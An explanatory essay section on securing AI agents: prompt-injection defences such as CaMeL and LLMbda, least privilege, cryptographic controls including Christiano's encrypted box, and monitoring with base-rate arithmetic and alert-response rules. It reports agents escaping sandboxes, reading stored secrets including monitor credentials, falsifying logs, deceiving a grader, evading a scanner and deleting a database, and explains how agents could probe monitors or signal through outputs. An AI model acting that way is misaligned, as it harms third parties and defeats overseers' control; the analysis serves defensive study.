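Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out office, banking and travel tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material they read. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance. But in later tests in *AgentSys* (2026), which used the small model GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed from 63.54% to 29.97% while cutting the attack success rate from 30.66% to zero.

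CaMeL reduces task completion less for more capable models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in teams of agents, where a coordinator assigns work to specialists. Applying CaMeL to every agent cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate set of professional tasks, it lowered the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

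The benefit varied even more than the loss of completed tasks. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, and none of the 949 succeeded against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't make GPT-5.5 immune, since researchers who adapted their attacks to their targets have had some success against every frontier model they tried. Still, a company that added CaMeL to GPT-5.5 would lose a noticeable share of its completed tasks for a benefit that this test can't detect. The case for accepting that loss is that CaMeL fixes the agent's plan, so hostile text can't change it, however persuasive the text is.

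These tests used CaMeL's fixed plans but left its policies switched off. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, switched them on for AgentDojo's banking tasks. In the runs that finished, CaMeL blocked every attack, but it completed only 18 of 48 tasks, about half as many as without the policies. A strict policy forbids untrusted information from influencing an action, but many ordinary tasks require this, such as paying the amount printed on a bill.

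Garby and colleagues also sorted 144 combinations of task and attack by what the attacker needed. In 97, the attack required a step that the user's task would never include, such as a payment when the user asked for a summary of recent spending. Fixing the plan in advance generally blocks these attacks. In the other 47, the attacker could succeed within the plan, for example by changing who receives a payment. Policies mainly address those cases, so a designer could reasonably use fixed plans everywhere and reserve strict policies for tools that move money or data.

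### The designs that followed in 2026

Garby and colleagues wanted to keep the protection without losing half of the tasks. They also found that CaMeL's labels missed some indirect ways for a secret to influence later steps. Their alternative, LLMbda, is a small programming language in which every value carries a label. They used Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, to prove that the labels work. Roughly, the theorem is that if two runs differ only in their secret data, each public output is equally likely in both, setting aside whether the program finishes. The same guarantee keeps untrusted data from influencing trusted results.

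Some tasks need an exception to that rule, so LLMbda lets the planner mark an untrusted value as trusted. This exception, called an endorsement, appears in the plan, where a person can inspect it. On the banking tasks, an agent built this way completed roughly twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsements, LLMbda blocks this attack but also can't pay a legitimate bill from a file. Garby and colleagues note that four independent systems were left with much the same unsolved cases. They treat these cases as a limit on the whole approach, because the user did tell the agent to follow the file.

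LLMbda also comes closer than CaMeL to the aim of the security framing, which is protection that doesn't depend on the model's goals. CaMeL relies on its planner to write an honest plan. LLMbda's guarantee holds even if an attacker fully controls the planning model, provided that the plan contains no endorsements and developers built the right checks into the tools.

Another successor to CaMeL, *CaMeLoT* (2026), lets software verify a plan before it runs. It adds temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. CaMeL itself applies a policy only when the program is about to use a tool, by which point it may already have done part of the task.

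Adapting the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen has been harder. Such an agent normally looks at the screen before each click, but in this design the planner must not see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out in advance what to do in each likely situation, such as when a cookie banner appears. The plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four in AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker can't add a step to such a plan, but can still use deceptive screen content to push the agent down a branch that the planner meant for a different situation.

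*INFUSE* (2026) found even less benefit for agents that type commands into a command line. A simplified restriction in the style of CaMeL did not measurably change how often attacks succeeded. This result applies only to the benchmark's own adaptation, not to the full system, but it is still a useful warning because coding agents do much of their work on the command line. Writing a policy for the command line is harder than writing one for a tool that only sends email, because a single command can do almost anything on the machine.

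### Where least privilege runs out

An agent with a broad task needs broad access. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a paper by 11 researchers whose designs make agents more secure by preventing them from solving arbitrary tasks, but companies buy agents largely because they can take on such tasks. An agent whose job is to fix whatever is wrong with a booking site must read logs, change code and restart servers, and nobody can list in advance what else it will need. The engineer can apply least privilege faithfully and still give the agent access to most of the system. Granting access in stages reduces the exposure but requires more approvals.

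Permissions also accumulate. Hardy's compiler was safe when first written, and became dangerous when somebody later gave it access to its own directory for a good reason. Tymshare created new security problems each time it loosened its rules and broke legitimate programs each time it tightened them. Eventually, the rule for opening a file contained 14 "ands" and "ors". An email assistant can accumulate permissions in the same way, as its user adds access to the calendar for one task and the customer database for another and removes neither.

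It can also be hard to tell what an agent can access. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of an administrator checking whether a user called O'Hara could get at a certain file. The administrator has to check whether O'Hara already has access, whether O'Hara can change who has access, and whether O'Hara can change who may make that change. Similarly, an agent that can issue new tokens or edit its own settings has, in practice, whatever access those tokens or settings could give it.

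Shared services can undo the separation between agents that each look well confined. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to share as little machinery as possible between users, because anything shared is a possible path between them. The package service that connected OpenAI's sandboxes is a recent example. Messages between agents can have the same effect. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database. The agent that read the database and the coordinator both handled the planted text as untrusted data. The coordinator then included it in a message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as instructions from its user and emailed private data to an outsider. In their main test, 0.2% of attacks still succeeded, all in this way.

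Their remedy sends instructions and data between agents in separate parts of the message, much as databases now do. It reduced successful attacks to zero but lowered the share of completed tasks by another 3.2 percentage points on average. Lampson had stated the general rule in 1973 that any untrusted program called by a confined program must also be confined. The rule exempts trusted programs, such as the operating system. In a modern company, these may include the login system, the shared drive and the service that supplies software packages, and an agent's confinement is only as secure as the weakest of those it can reach.

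## What can cryptography secure, and what can it not?

An access restriction depends on the software that enforces it, and OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes through a flaw in such software. Cryptography can make some restrictions hold even after a break-in. For example, a thief who copies an encrypted file can't read it without the key. This protection works only if the defender keeps the key secret and the underlying mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe. AI made some of those beliefs less certain in 2026.

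### Encrypting a model's weights

A company can encrypt weights in storage with AES, the standard cipher for scrambling data with a secret key. Someone who steals a disk or a backup then learns little more than the size of the model. This assumes AES is sound and the thief doesn't also find the key.

To use stored weights, a server must decrypt them and load them into its chips' memory, where anyone with full control of the server may be able to copy them. Disk encryption therefore gives little protection against an intruder with administrator access. OpenAI's agents had that access to one of the company's research clusters by 19 July 2026.

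Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while the model runs. The processor keeps a program's memory encrypted and decrypts it only inside the chip, so the operating system and the cloud company's administrators see only encrypted data. The owner of the weights has to trust the chip's designers instead of the administrators. Researchers have broken several such designs, often by measuring side effects such as timing, which are closely related to Lampson's covert channels. Encrypting memory also doesn't stop a bug in the protected program from leaking the weights.

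### Signing commands and software

A digital signature uses two linked keys. The owner uses a private key to compute the signature from a message, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The check fails if even a single character of the message has changed. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this message, provided the person checking has the right public key. Commands also need a serial number or an expiry time, because otherwise an eavesdropper could resend an old one.

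Signed commands could have saved PocketOS's database if Railway had accepted a deletion only with a signature from a key on Jer Crane's phone. The agent could then have requested the deletion but not authorised it. If the key had been on the agent's own machine, requiring a signature would have protected the database no better than requiring the token the agent already had.

Signatures help less with prompt injection. A user could sign every request, and a stranger's email would lack that signature, but the model might still follow instructions in the email. Ordinary software outside the model has to check the signature and block any action that the signed request doesn't cover.

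Publishers sign software so that customers' computers can reject altered copies. The signature shows where the code came from, but not that it is safe. During the British government's test, an agent pressed the maintainer of a public software project to approve malicious code. Had the maintainer agreed, the code could have gone out under the project's genuine signature. Old keys are another weakness. Valsorda points out in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that authentication is secure only once a system no longer trusts any vulnerable key, since an attacker needs to forge only one.

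### Proving what a computer did

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to someone elsewhere which program it has started. A chip in the computer computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if the program changes, and signs it with a private key that the manufacturer built in. A hospital could refuse to send patient records to a cloud server until the server proves it is running the agreed software and model.

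The hospital has to trust the manufacturer and know what the program with that fingerprint does. OpenAI's package service could have passed a fingerprint check in July despite its zero-day, because the flaw was in the genuine program. Formal verification can supply some of the evidence about what a program does.

A tamper-evident log reveals changes to the record of what happened. Each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so anyone who changes or removes an old entry breaks the chain. An attacker who controlled the whole log could recompute the hashes from the altered entry onward, so the operator regularly sends the latest hash to somebody outside the attacker's reach. This partly answers Saltzer and Schroeder's worry about a clever attacker who erases the evidence, since the operator can detect the erasure but can't recover the missing entry from the log.

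A hash chain can't make an entry true. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified small parts of the record of their own actions, and the chain would have preserved the false version. The entries therefore have to come from software that the agent doesn't control.

A proof of computation doesn't need special hardware. Whoever runs a program publishes the result with a short proof that the program produces that output from the given input. Checking the proof takes much less work than running the program again. A zero-knowledge proof can also hide some of the inputs, so an AI company could show that an answer came from the model an outside laboratory had tested, without revealing the weights. But producing such a proof takes many times more computing than the original calculation, which makes routine use with large models impractical for now. The proof also shows only that the calculation was done correctly,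 not that the answer is true. When Cursor's support agent invented a company policy, a valid proof would have confirmed only that the model produced that answer.

Cryptographers have also proved limits on how well people can check AI from outside. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of its answers will reveal. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that for some models no efficient external filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Neither theorem shows that a typical model has a backdoor or that a typical filter is useless. But even perfect proof that a server is running the tested model does not rule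 out a backdoor that the tests could not have found.

### Christiano's encrypted box

The tools above keep intruders away from a company's secrets and records. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Paul Christiano (2010) proposed using encryption to protect the world from an AI that might be hostile and far cleverer than its keepers, while still getting useful work out of it.

The proposal uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data it can't read. If E(a) and E(b) are the encrypted forms of two numbers, the computer can produce E(a + b) and E(a × b) without learning a, b or either result. Any program can be broken down into additions and multiplications of ones and zeros, so in principle the computer can run any program this way, including an AI. The scheme then works as follows:

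1. **Inputs.** The keepers encrypt the AI's code, and all the data it needs, with a public key.
2. **Computation.** A computer runs the encrypted AI using only that public key. Everything the AI produces stays encrypted.
3. **Key.** The secret key, which can decrypt the results, stays isolated from that computer.
4. **Released output.** The keepers destroy the AI and run an automatic test on its encrypted output. They decrypt a single bit, which tells them whether the output passed, and they decrypt the output itself only if it did.

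In Christiano's main example, the AI has to write a second AI that the test can certify as friendly. If the first AI succeeds, the keepers run the second AI, also encrypted, and decrypt only the second AI's output.

This is a much stronger guarantee than a sandbox offers. An observer could learn nothing useful about what the AI was doing, even from the computer's heat and radiation. Distinguishing the AI's run from that of a harmless program would amount to breaking the encryption. The guarantee depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and on the key staying secret. Christiano noted that using the key gives off radiation from which a sufficiently powerful AI might recover it, and suggested doing that step on a quantum computer. Christiano thought a formal proof of security would require the keepers to shred the key,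 so that an AI could recover it only by interacting with the shredded key.

*FHE Can't Save Us*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that homomorphic encryption requires between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times as much computation as running the same program unencrypted. At those rates, an answer that normally takes a minute would take between 17 hours and almost two years. The post says breakthroughs in algorithms and hardware might reduce the overhead to between 10 and 100 times, but that any company would be unlikely to accept even that while its competitors didn't. It also warns that whoever held the key would decide whether to release a superintelligence.

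Splitting the key among several countries or institutions would spread that power, because no single one could decrypt anything alone. The post estimates that also splitting the computation among them, using secure multi-party computation, would multiply the computation required by another 100 or more. A commenter on the post would drop homomorphic encryption and use only multi-party computation, which the commenter expects to be orders of magnitude faster and not to rely on unproven assumptions that certain problems are hard to solve. The keepers would then have to trust that not too many of the parties would secretly pool what they held.

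Even if the box were unbreakable and added no overhead, the output it releases could still be dangerous. If only one answer can pass the test, the AI can only choose whether to supply it. If k answers can pass, the AI can use its choice among them to send a message of up to log₂ k bits. With 1,024 acceptable answers, that is 10 bits, which is hard to abuse. An essay or a large program can carry far more, including manipulation or hidden code. Christiano acknowledged this problem and called the need for a safe automatic screen the main caveat.

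The box therefore suits questions whose answers a machine can check completely. For a mathematical conjecture, the keepers could even release only the fact that a valid proof exists. The box is much less suited to obtaining a friendly AI. One commenter on Christiano's post thought it very unlikely that people could prove that a mind built by a hostile superintelligence was friendly, yet be unable to build a friendly one themselves. Someone replied that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, but admitted that even defining friendliness formally might be as hard as the original problem. Without that definition, the keepers can't safely release the friendly AI they wanted, even if the box holds.

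### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In late October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1999 about a logic problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, and the problem is to decide whether any assignment of values satisfies them all. The hypothesis was that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for the hardest formulas with n variables.

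Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Leaving aside a smaller factor, the new algorithm takes at most 2^(C·n·log log n/√log n) steps for some constant C. Because log log n/√log n approaches zero as n grows, the algorithm eventually takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps for any constant c > 0. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes the hypothesis, and both companies' proofs have Lean versions.

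The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis does not by itself break any cipher. Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that the hypothesis concerned the worst case. It could have been true with only a few hard formulas of each size, whereas a cipher needs almost every randomly chosen key to be hard to find. Even if the hypothesis had been true, it would not have guaranteed that any cipher was secure.

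The new algorithm's advantage also grows extremely slowly with the number of variables. If C is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the fraction is exactly 1 for 65,536 variables, so the bound is no better than trying every assignment. The fraction falls to a half only at 2^256 variables, far more than any computer could store. Finding a 128-bit AES key by trial and error takes at most 2^128 attempts. Rewriting that search as a 3-SAT formula adds thousands of variables, which makes the new bound far worse than 2^128. Fortnow describes the same obstacle for the travelling salesman problem, where the translation adds so many variables that the new algorithm is no improvement.

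Cryptographers did lose some evidence. For example, Aggarwal and Gupta had assumed the hypothesis to show that certain lattice problems are hard. Fortnow stresses that such conclusions may still be true, but they now need another argument.

The methods behind the refutation may matter more to cryptography than the refutation itself. In *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, kjfriedo reports that researchers in Bochum posted an algorithm at the end of October for the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects many web connections and signatures. The algorithm runs on ordinary computers, and its running time grows more slowly than exponentially. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote with prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, extends the technique to some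 lattice problems under explicit assumptions. It does not claim a practical attack, because the method would overtake existing ones only at astronomical problem sizes.

### Which systems are affected

The attacks on 1024-bit RSA are more concrete. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring, or recovering two large prime numbers from their product. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found a way to factor 1024-bit keys with fewer resources and reduced the resources needed to forge signatures made with them. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) describes a separate method from September that is practical against 1024-bit keys. It also lowers the estimated security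 of larger keys in some uses but does not come close to breaking them.

Websites should be safe from both attacks because the web's certificate system dropped 1024-bit RSA more than a decade ago (McPherrin, 2026, *I’ve factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*). The keys at risk are those in old equipment and software that nobody has updated.

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The NSA and two other US government bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography*). The NSA didn't specify which systems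 were affected (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

Specialists have interpreted the NSA's guidance differently. Valsorda noticed that the agency wants operators to look for elliptic curves smaller than 384 bits, but not for RSA, and inferred that the common 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already specified 384-bit curves and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. This is a good objection, since the NSA would probably have published the same list without any new attack. The experts in Geller (2026), *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption, but they also advise businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

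Lattices are a separate worry, because the main post-quantum standards depend on them. In July, an AI-assisted attack roughly halved the security, measured in bits, of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that nobody had deployed. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explains that larger keys could restore the lost security but would reduce the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction. Shortly before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published a theoretical result that it said would "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" without affecting today's systems. The US standards agency NIST (2026) assessed that result and remains confident in its post-quantum standards.

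| Use | What it usually relies on | Effect of these results |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting stored weights | AES or a similar cipher | None in practice |
| Sending weights or data over a network | Elliptic curves, increasingly combined with lattices | In doubt for 256-bit curves used alone |
| Signatures and attestation | Elliptic curves or RSA | 1024-bit RSA weakened; 256-bit curves in doubt |
| Tamper-evident logs | Hash functions | None |
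| Short proofs of computation | Hash functions or elliptic curves | In doubt for 256-bit curves |
| Homomorphic encryption | Structured lattices | Less long-term confidence |

For an AI company, the most urgent case is data sent over a network, because an eavesdropper can record it now and decrypt it years later. A forged signature, by contrast, is useful only while somebody still trusts the key. Christiano's box could become even slower, because an easier lattice problem would require larger keys and more computation.

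Otto (2026) concludes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that being able to change algorithms matters more than confidence in any one of them. Changing algorithms is harder for attestation than for most software, because the manufacturer builds the signing key into the chip.

### Permission and judgement

Suppose the company with the email assistant adopts every practical tool described here. It encrypts the payroll file and gives the assistant a key, because some of the user's tasks require the file. The user signs a request to answer routine mail. An attested server runs the approved software and model. The assistant then follows instructions hidden in a stranger's email and replies with the payroll file over an encrypted connection. The log records every step accurately. Every cryptographic check succeeds, because the assistant was allowed to open the file and to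 send replies.

If the company withheld the payroll key from the assistant, no email could make it read the file. Cryptography works well when the company can state in advance who may read, run or alter something. But suppose the assistant's job includes sending the payroll to an outside accountant every month, and a fraudster takes over the accountant's mailbox and asks for another copy. The address, the file and the permissions are the same as for a genuine request. Cryptography can enforce the rule that the accountant may have the file, but it can't determine whether sending it this time is a good idea. That takes judgement from the assistant or from someone watching what it does.

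## What does monitoring catch, and who acts on it?

Monitoring an agent while it works can catch things that a permission check can't, such as a request for the payroll file that seems to come from an accountant but is out of character for them. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), monitoring prevents harm by triggering automatic safeguards or human review. An alarm that triggers neither does little to prevent harm, as OpenAI found in the weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

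### What a monitor can see

The most direct evidence is the commands the agent runs and the results it gets back. Network traffic shows which machines it contacts. On 27 June 2026, a security tool at OpenAI raised an alarm about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which are open. Account use shows who logs in and what they do with their permissions. Unusual requests linked to the package service's accounts set off the alarm on 19 July.

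Language models also write out reasoning as they work, which can show what an agent is trying to do and sometimes includes an acknowledgment that it shouldn't. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a study from AISI, reports that developers now commonly have a second language model read the agent's actions, its reasoning or both, alongside ordinary security monitoring. The study also found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than the researchers had expected.

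The timing of a check matters as much as its coverage. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitors its own coding agents with a system that reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end. That is soon enough to catch an agent that spends days moving through a network. At PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds, such a review would only have documented the loss. For irreversible actions, the monitor has to review the action before it goes ahead.

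A monitor also needs protection from the agents it watches. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, and Axios reports that these included credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool.

### Judging a step and judging a sequence

Suppose an assistant opens the payroll file, saves a summary in a shared folder and then invites an outside consultant to the folder. Together, these actions leak payroll information, but a monitor that looks at one action at a time might pass all three because each is routine office work.

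OpenAI built an internal model to work alone for very long periods. The model once got past a scanner while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. OpenAI concluded that a monitor has to assess what outcome a series of actions is working towards, as well as whether each action is allowed. It stopped using the model internally and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence and can pause a session. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

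OpenAI already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, as it did in its later check on the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz welcomes the monitoring as one layer of defence but rejects it as a medium- or long-term solution, since it catches the model's attempts without changing why the model makes them. Mowshowitz wants OpenAI to use each alarm to find out what is wrong with the model, because otherwise the company will keep patching individual failures while the models get better at producing new ones.

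### A thousand false alarms for ten true ones

Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. The monitor catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day it catches 9.9 of the ten harmful actions and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real.

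More generally, let p be the share of actions that are harmful, s the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags, and f the share of harmless actions that it flags. The probability that an alarm is real is then

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Here p is 0.00001. Raising s from 99% to 100% hardly changes the result, but cutting f changes it a lot. The last row of the table assumes that each task has 200 actions, the ten harmful actions fall in ten different tasks, and the monitor judges each finished task once with the same accuracy.

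| Monitor | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.001% | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.1%, but judges 5,000 whole tasks | 9.9 | 5 | 66% |

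Judging whole tasks helps so much because there are far fewer harmless tasks than harmless commands. But assuming equal accuracy on both is generous, since a long record is harder to judge than a single command. Judging the whole task may also mean the damage is done before the monitor flags it.

The first monitor in the table would need about 30 full-time employees to check its alarms, before allowing for holidays. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, 1,010 alarms a day take 168 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts, every day of the week. The staff would see roughly a hundred false alarms for each true one, and people who see that many tend to start dismissing alarms without reading them.

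Automatic shutdown saves staff time but interrupts the work. If each action in a harmless task has an independent 0.1% chance of raising an alarm, and any alarm stops the whole task, a task of 200 actions has an 18% chance of being stopped (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). Few customers would keep an agent that abandoned almost a fifth of its jobs because of false alarms. The company could instead block only the flagged action and let the agent carry on, but then a persistent agent can keep trying to get past the monitor. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the agent is more likely than not to succeed within 69 attempts. Mowshowitz adds that a capable agent that can see what the system flags will eventually work out what it doesn't flag.

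A sensible compromise is to decide who acts on an alarm by how much harm a mistaken stop would do. Engineers can restart a test run the next morning, so the system can stop it at the first serious alarm. An agent that is halfway through moving a hospital's records may do more harm by stopping than by continuing, so a person should review the alarm first.

Real monitors can produce far fewer alarms than the one in this example. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's system for coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts over tens of millions of sessions, and none at the highest level. That is at most one moderate alert per 10,000 sessions, few enough for people to read, but the count doesn't measure how much the system missed.

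### What OpenAI's staff saw between May and July

False alarms weren't OpenAI's main problem before the attack. Its staff received several true ones.

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. The people who later ran the security response didn't know about the board. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the port-sweep alarm of 27 June to an ExploitGym evaluation in which agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network. This diagnosis was correct and came two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

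The report doesn't explain that advice. One plausible reason is that the agents were doing a hacking exercise, where port sweeps are normal. A monitor is least useful when the permitted work looks like an attack. But the message board wasn't part of the exercise, and stopping a test would have done little harm.

On 5 July, after the package service crashed, responders discovered that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They repaired the service and restarted the tests, but the leaders responsible still didn't realize how significant the messages between agents were.

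Even on 19 July, when OpenAI did act, responders only began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC, more than five hours after the alarm at 12:03. In the meantime, the agents read the stored secrets and took control of one of the machines their test environment ran on.

OpenAI's claim that its present monitors would have given a day's warning is less reassuring because responders had two weeks in June and didn't stop the run. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response. This account of the warnings comes from OpenAI, because the outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues didn't cover the company's internal investigation or planned remedies.

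### The 30-minute rule

In June the evaluation went on because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. OpenAI now requires staff to have a reason to continue after its most severe alerts, such as those for an agent crossing a critical security boundary. These alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects the responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

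The rule would have required a pause at about 12:33 on 19 July, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets, if the alarm had counted as severe and had paged someone immediately. The monitors may add a further delay, because OpenAI says it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity becoming apparent. A response within an hour in total would still have been fast enough for the attack on Hugging Face, which took most of a day to spread.

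The rule only works if severe alerts are rare. If all 1,010 daily alarms in the example counted as severe and each took the full half hour, staff would have about 21 open at any moment. OpenAI is therefore defining severity levels that specify which behaviour staff must escalate. It is also deciding which teams must respond, who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. It is working on software that ends an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and eventually wants to fully automate shutdown for severe problems.

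OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and evaluation where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After its own agents acted against real people, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests until it had added real-time monitoring and tighter internet controls (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

### What three state laws require

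These are all internal rules, and the organisation doesn't have to tell anyone outside whether staff follow them. The National (2026) couldn't establish in July whether OpenAI had told federal authorities about the attack. The FBI declined to comment, and neither OpenAI nor the White House cyber office had responded. Hugging Face, the victim, said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

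Three American states have passed laws that make some reporting compulsory for the largest developers. These include California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers, compares the two. Both require companies to publish a safety framework, which sets out how they manage serious risks. California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, which matters when a team sees something that its leaders still don't know about two months later.

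Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor could ask for every severe alert from the past year, check how long each took to reach someone with authority to stop the run, and see what that person did. Incident reports would not provide this information, because most missed warnings don't lead to an incident.

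The attack on Hugging Face may well not have counted as a critical safety incident under California's SB 53. Most of the law's definition requires death, injury or an actual catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in an evaluation designed to elicit the deception. Nobody was hurt in the July attack, and the deception that investigators found was aimed mainly at an automated grader. A deletion like the one at PocketOS falls well below the threshold, so the public will still hear about such cases mainly when a victim chooses to speak.

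The length of the deadlines also matters less than when they start. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and told the public the next day, well within either limit. If the discovery of 27 June had been reportable, a 72-hour deadline would have brought it to a regulator by 30 June, 11 days before the break-in. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. But to get warnings that early, a regulator would have to accept reports of events that had harmed nobody, and if the threshold were too low, it would have the same problem with false alarms as the company.

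Compulsory investigations might also give a fuller picture than voluntary ones. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future influenced decisions they made while writing their report, although they stand by its conclusions. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations to look for the root causes of such behaviour. Investigators would be able to search training data for similar incidents and, ideally, retrain models without parts of the data to see what changes.

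### Making companies pay for what their agents do

OpenAI would have had to pay to extend its monitors to the July tests, but Hugging Face bore much of the harm from their absence. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do and that policymakers should make this clear. Liability works even when no regulator foresaw the failure.

A well-known American test for negligence comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Suppose that monitoring a set of tests costs $1 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $50 million loss by ten percentage points. The monitoring saves $5 million a year on average, so a careful company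 would pay for it. A company that never has to compensate the victims would pay the $1 million but receive none of the savings.

Under a negligence rule, the warnings of May and June would be important evidence about what OpenAI knew and could have prevented. State officials have begun asking for such evidence. Axios reported in late August that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the attack and that other attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents.

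The OpenAI case is unusually simple because one company trained the model, ran the test and owned the sandbox. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic made the model, Cursor made the agent, Railway accepted the deletion request, and PocketOS chose to use all three. If the rule is that the "AI company" pays, it is unclear which of them must pay. A court could divide the loss, but each company could argue that another was better placed to prevent it.

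Liability can also discourage monitoring, since a company that records every warning is creating evidence against itself. The law can counter this by treating a failure to monitor as negligence, or by making the company pay whether or not it was careless. Even with these rules, liability is a weak substitute for preventing the largest harms, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

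### Is attentive supervision enough?

Gyges (2026), in *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, argues that the remedy is to make people watch what their AI is doing, as society does with airlines, pharmacists, banks and power plants. Gyges attributes the so-called rogue agents to people who forgot to turn them off or weren't paying attention. Gyges says companies are mostly watching now, even without a law requiring it, because one large incident frightened them. As evidence, Gyges cites the lack of any comparable incident since July.

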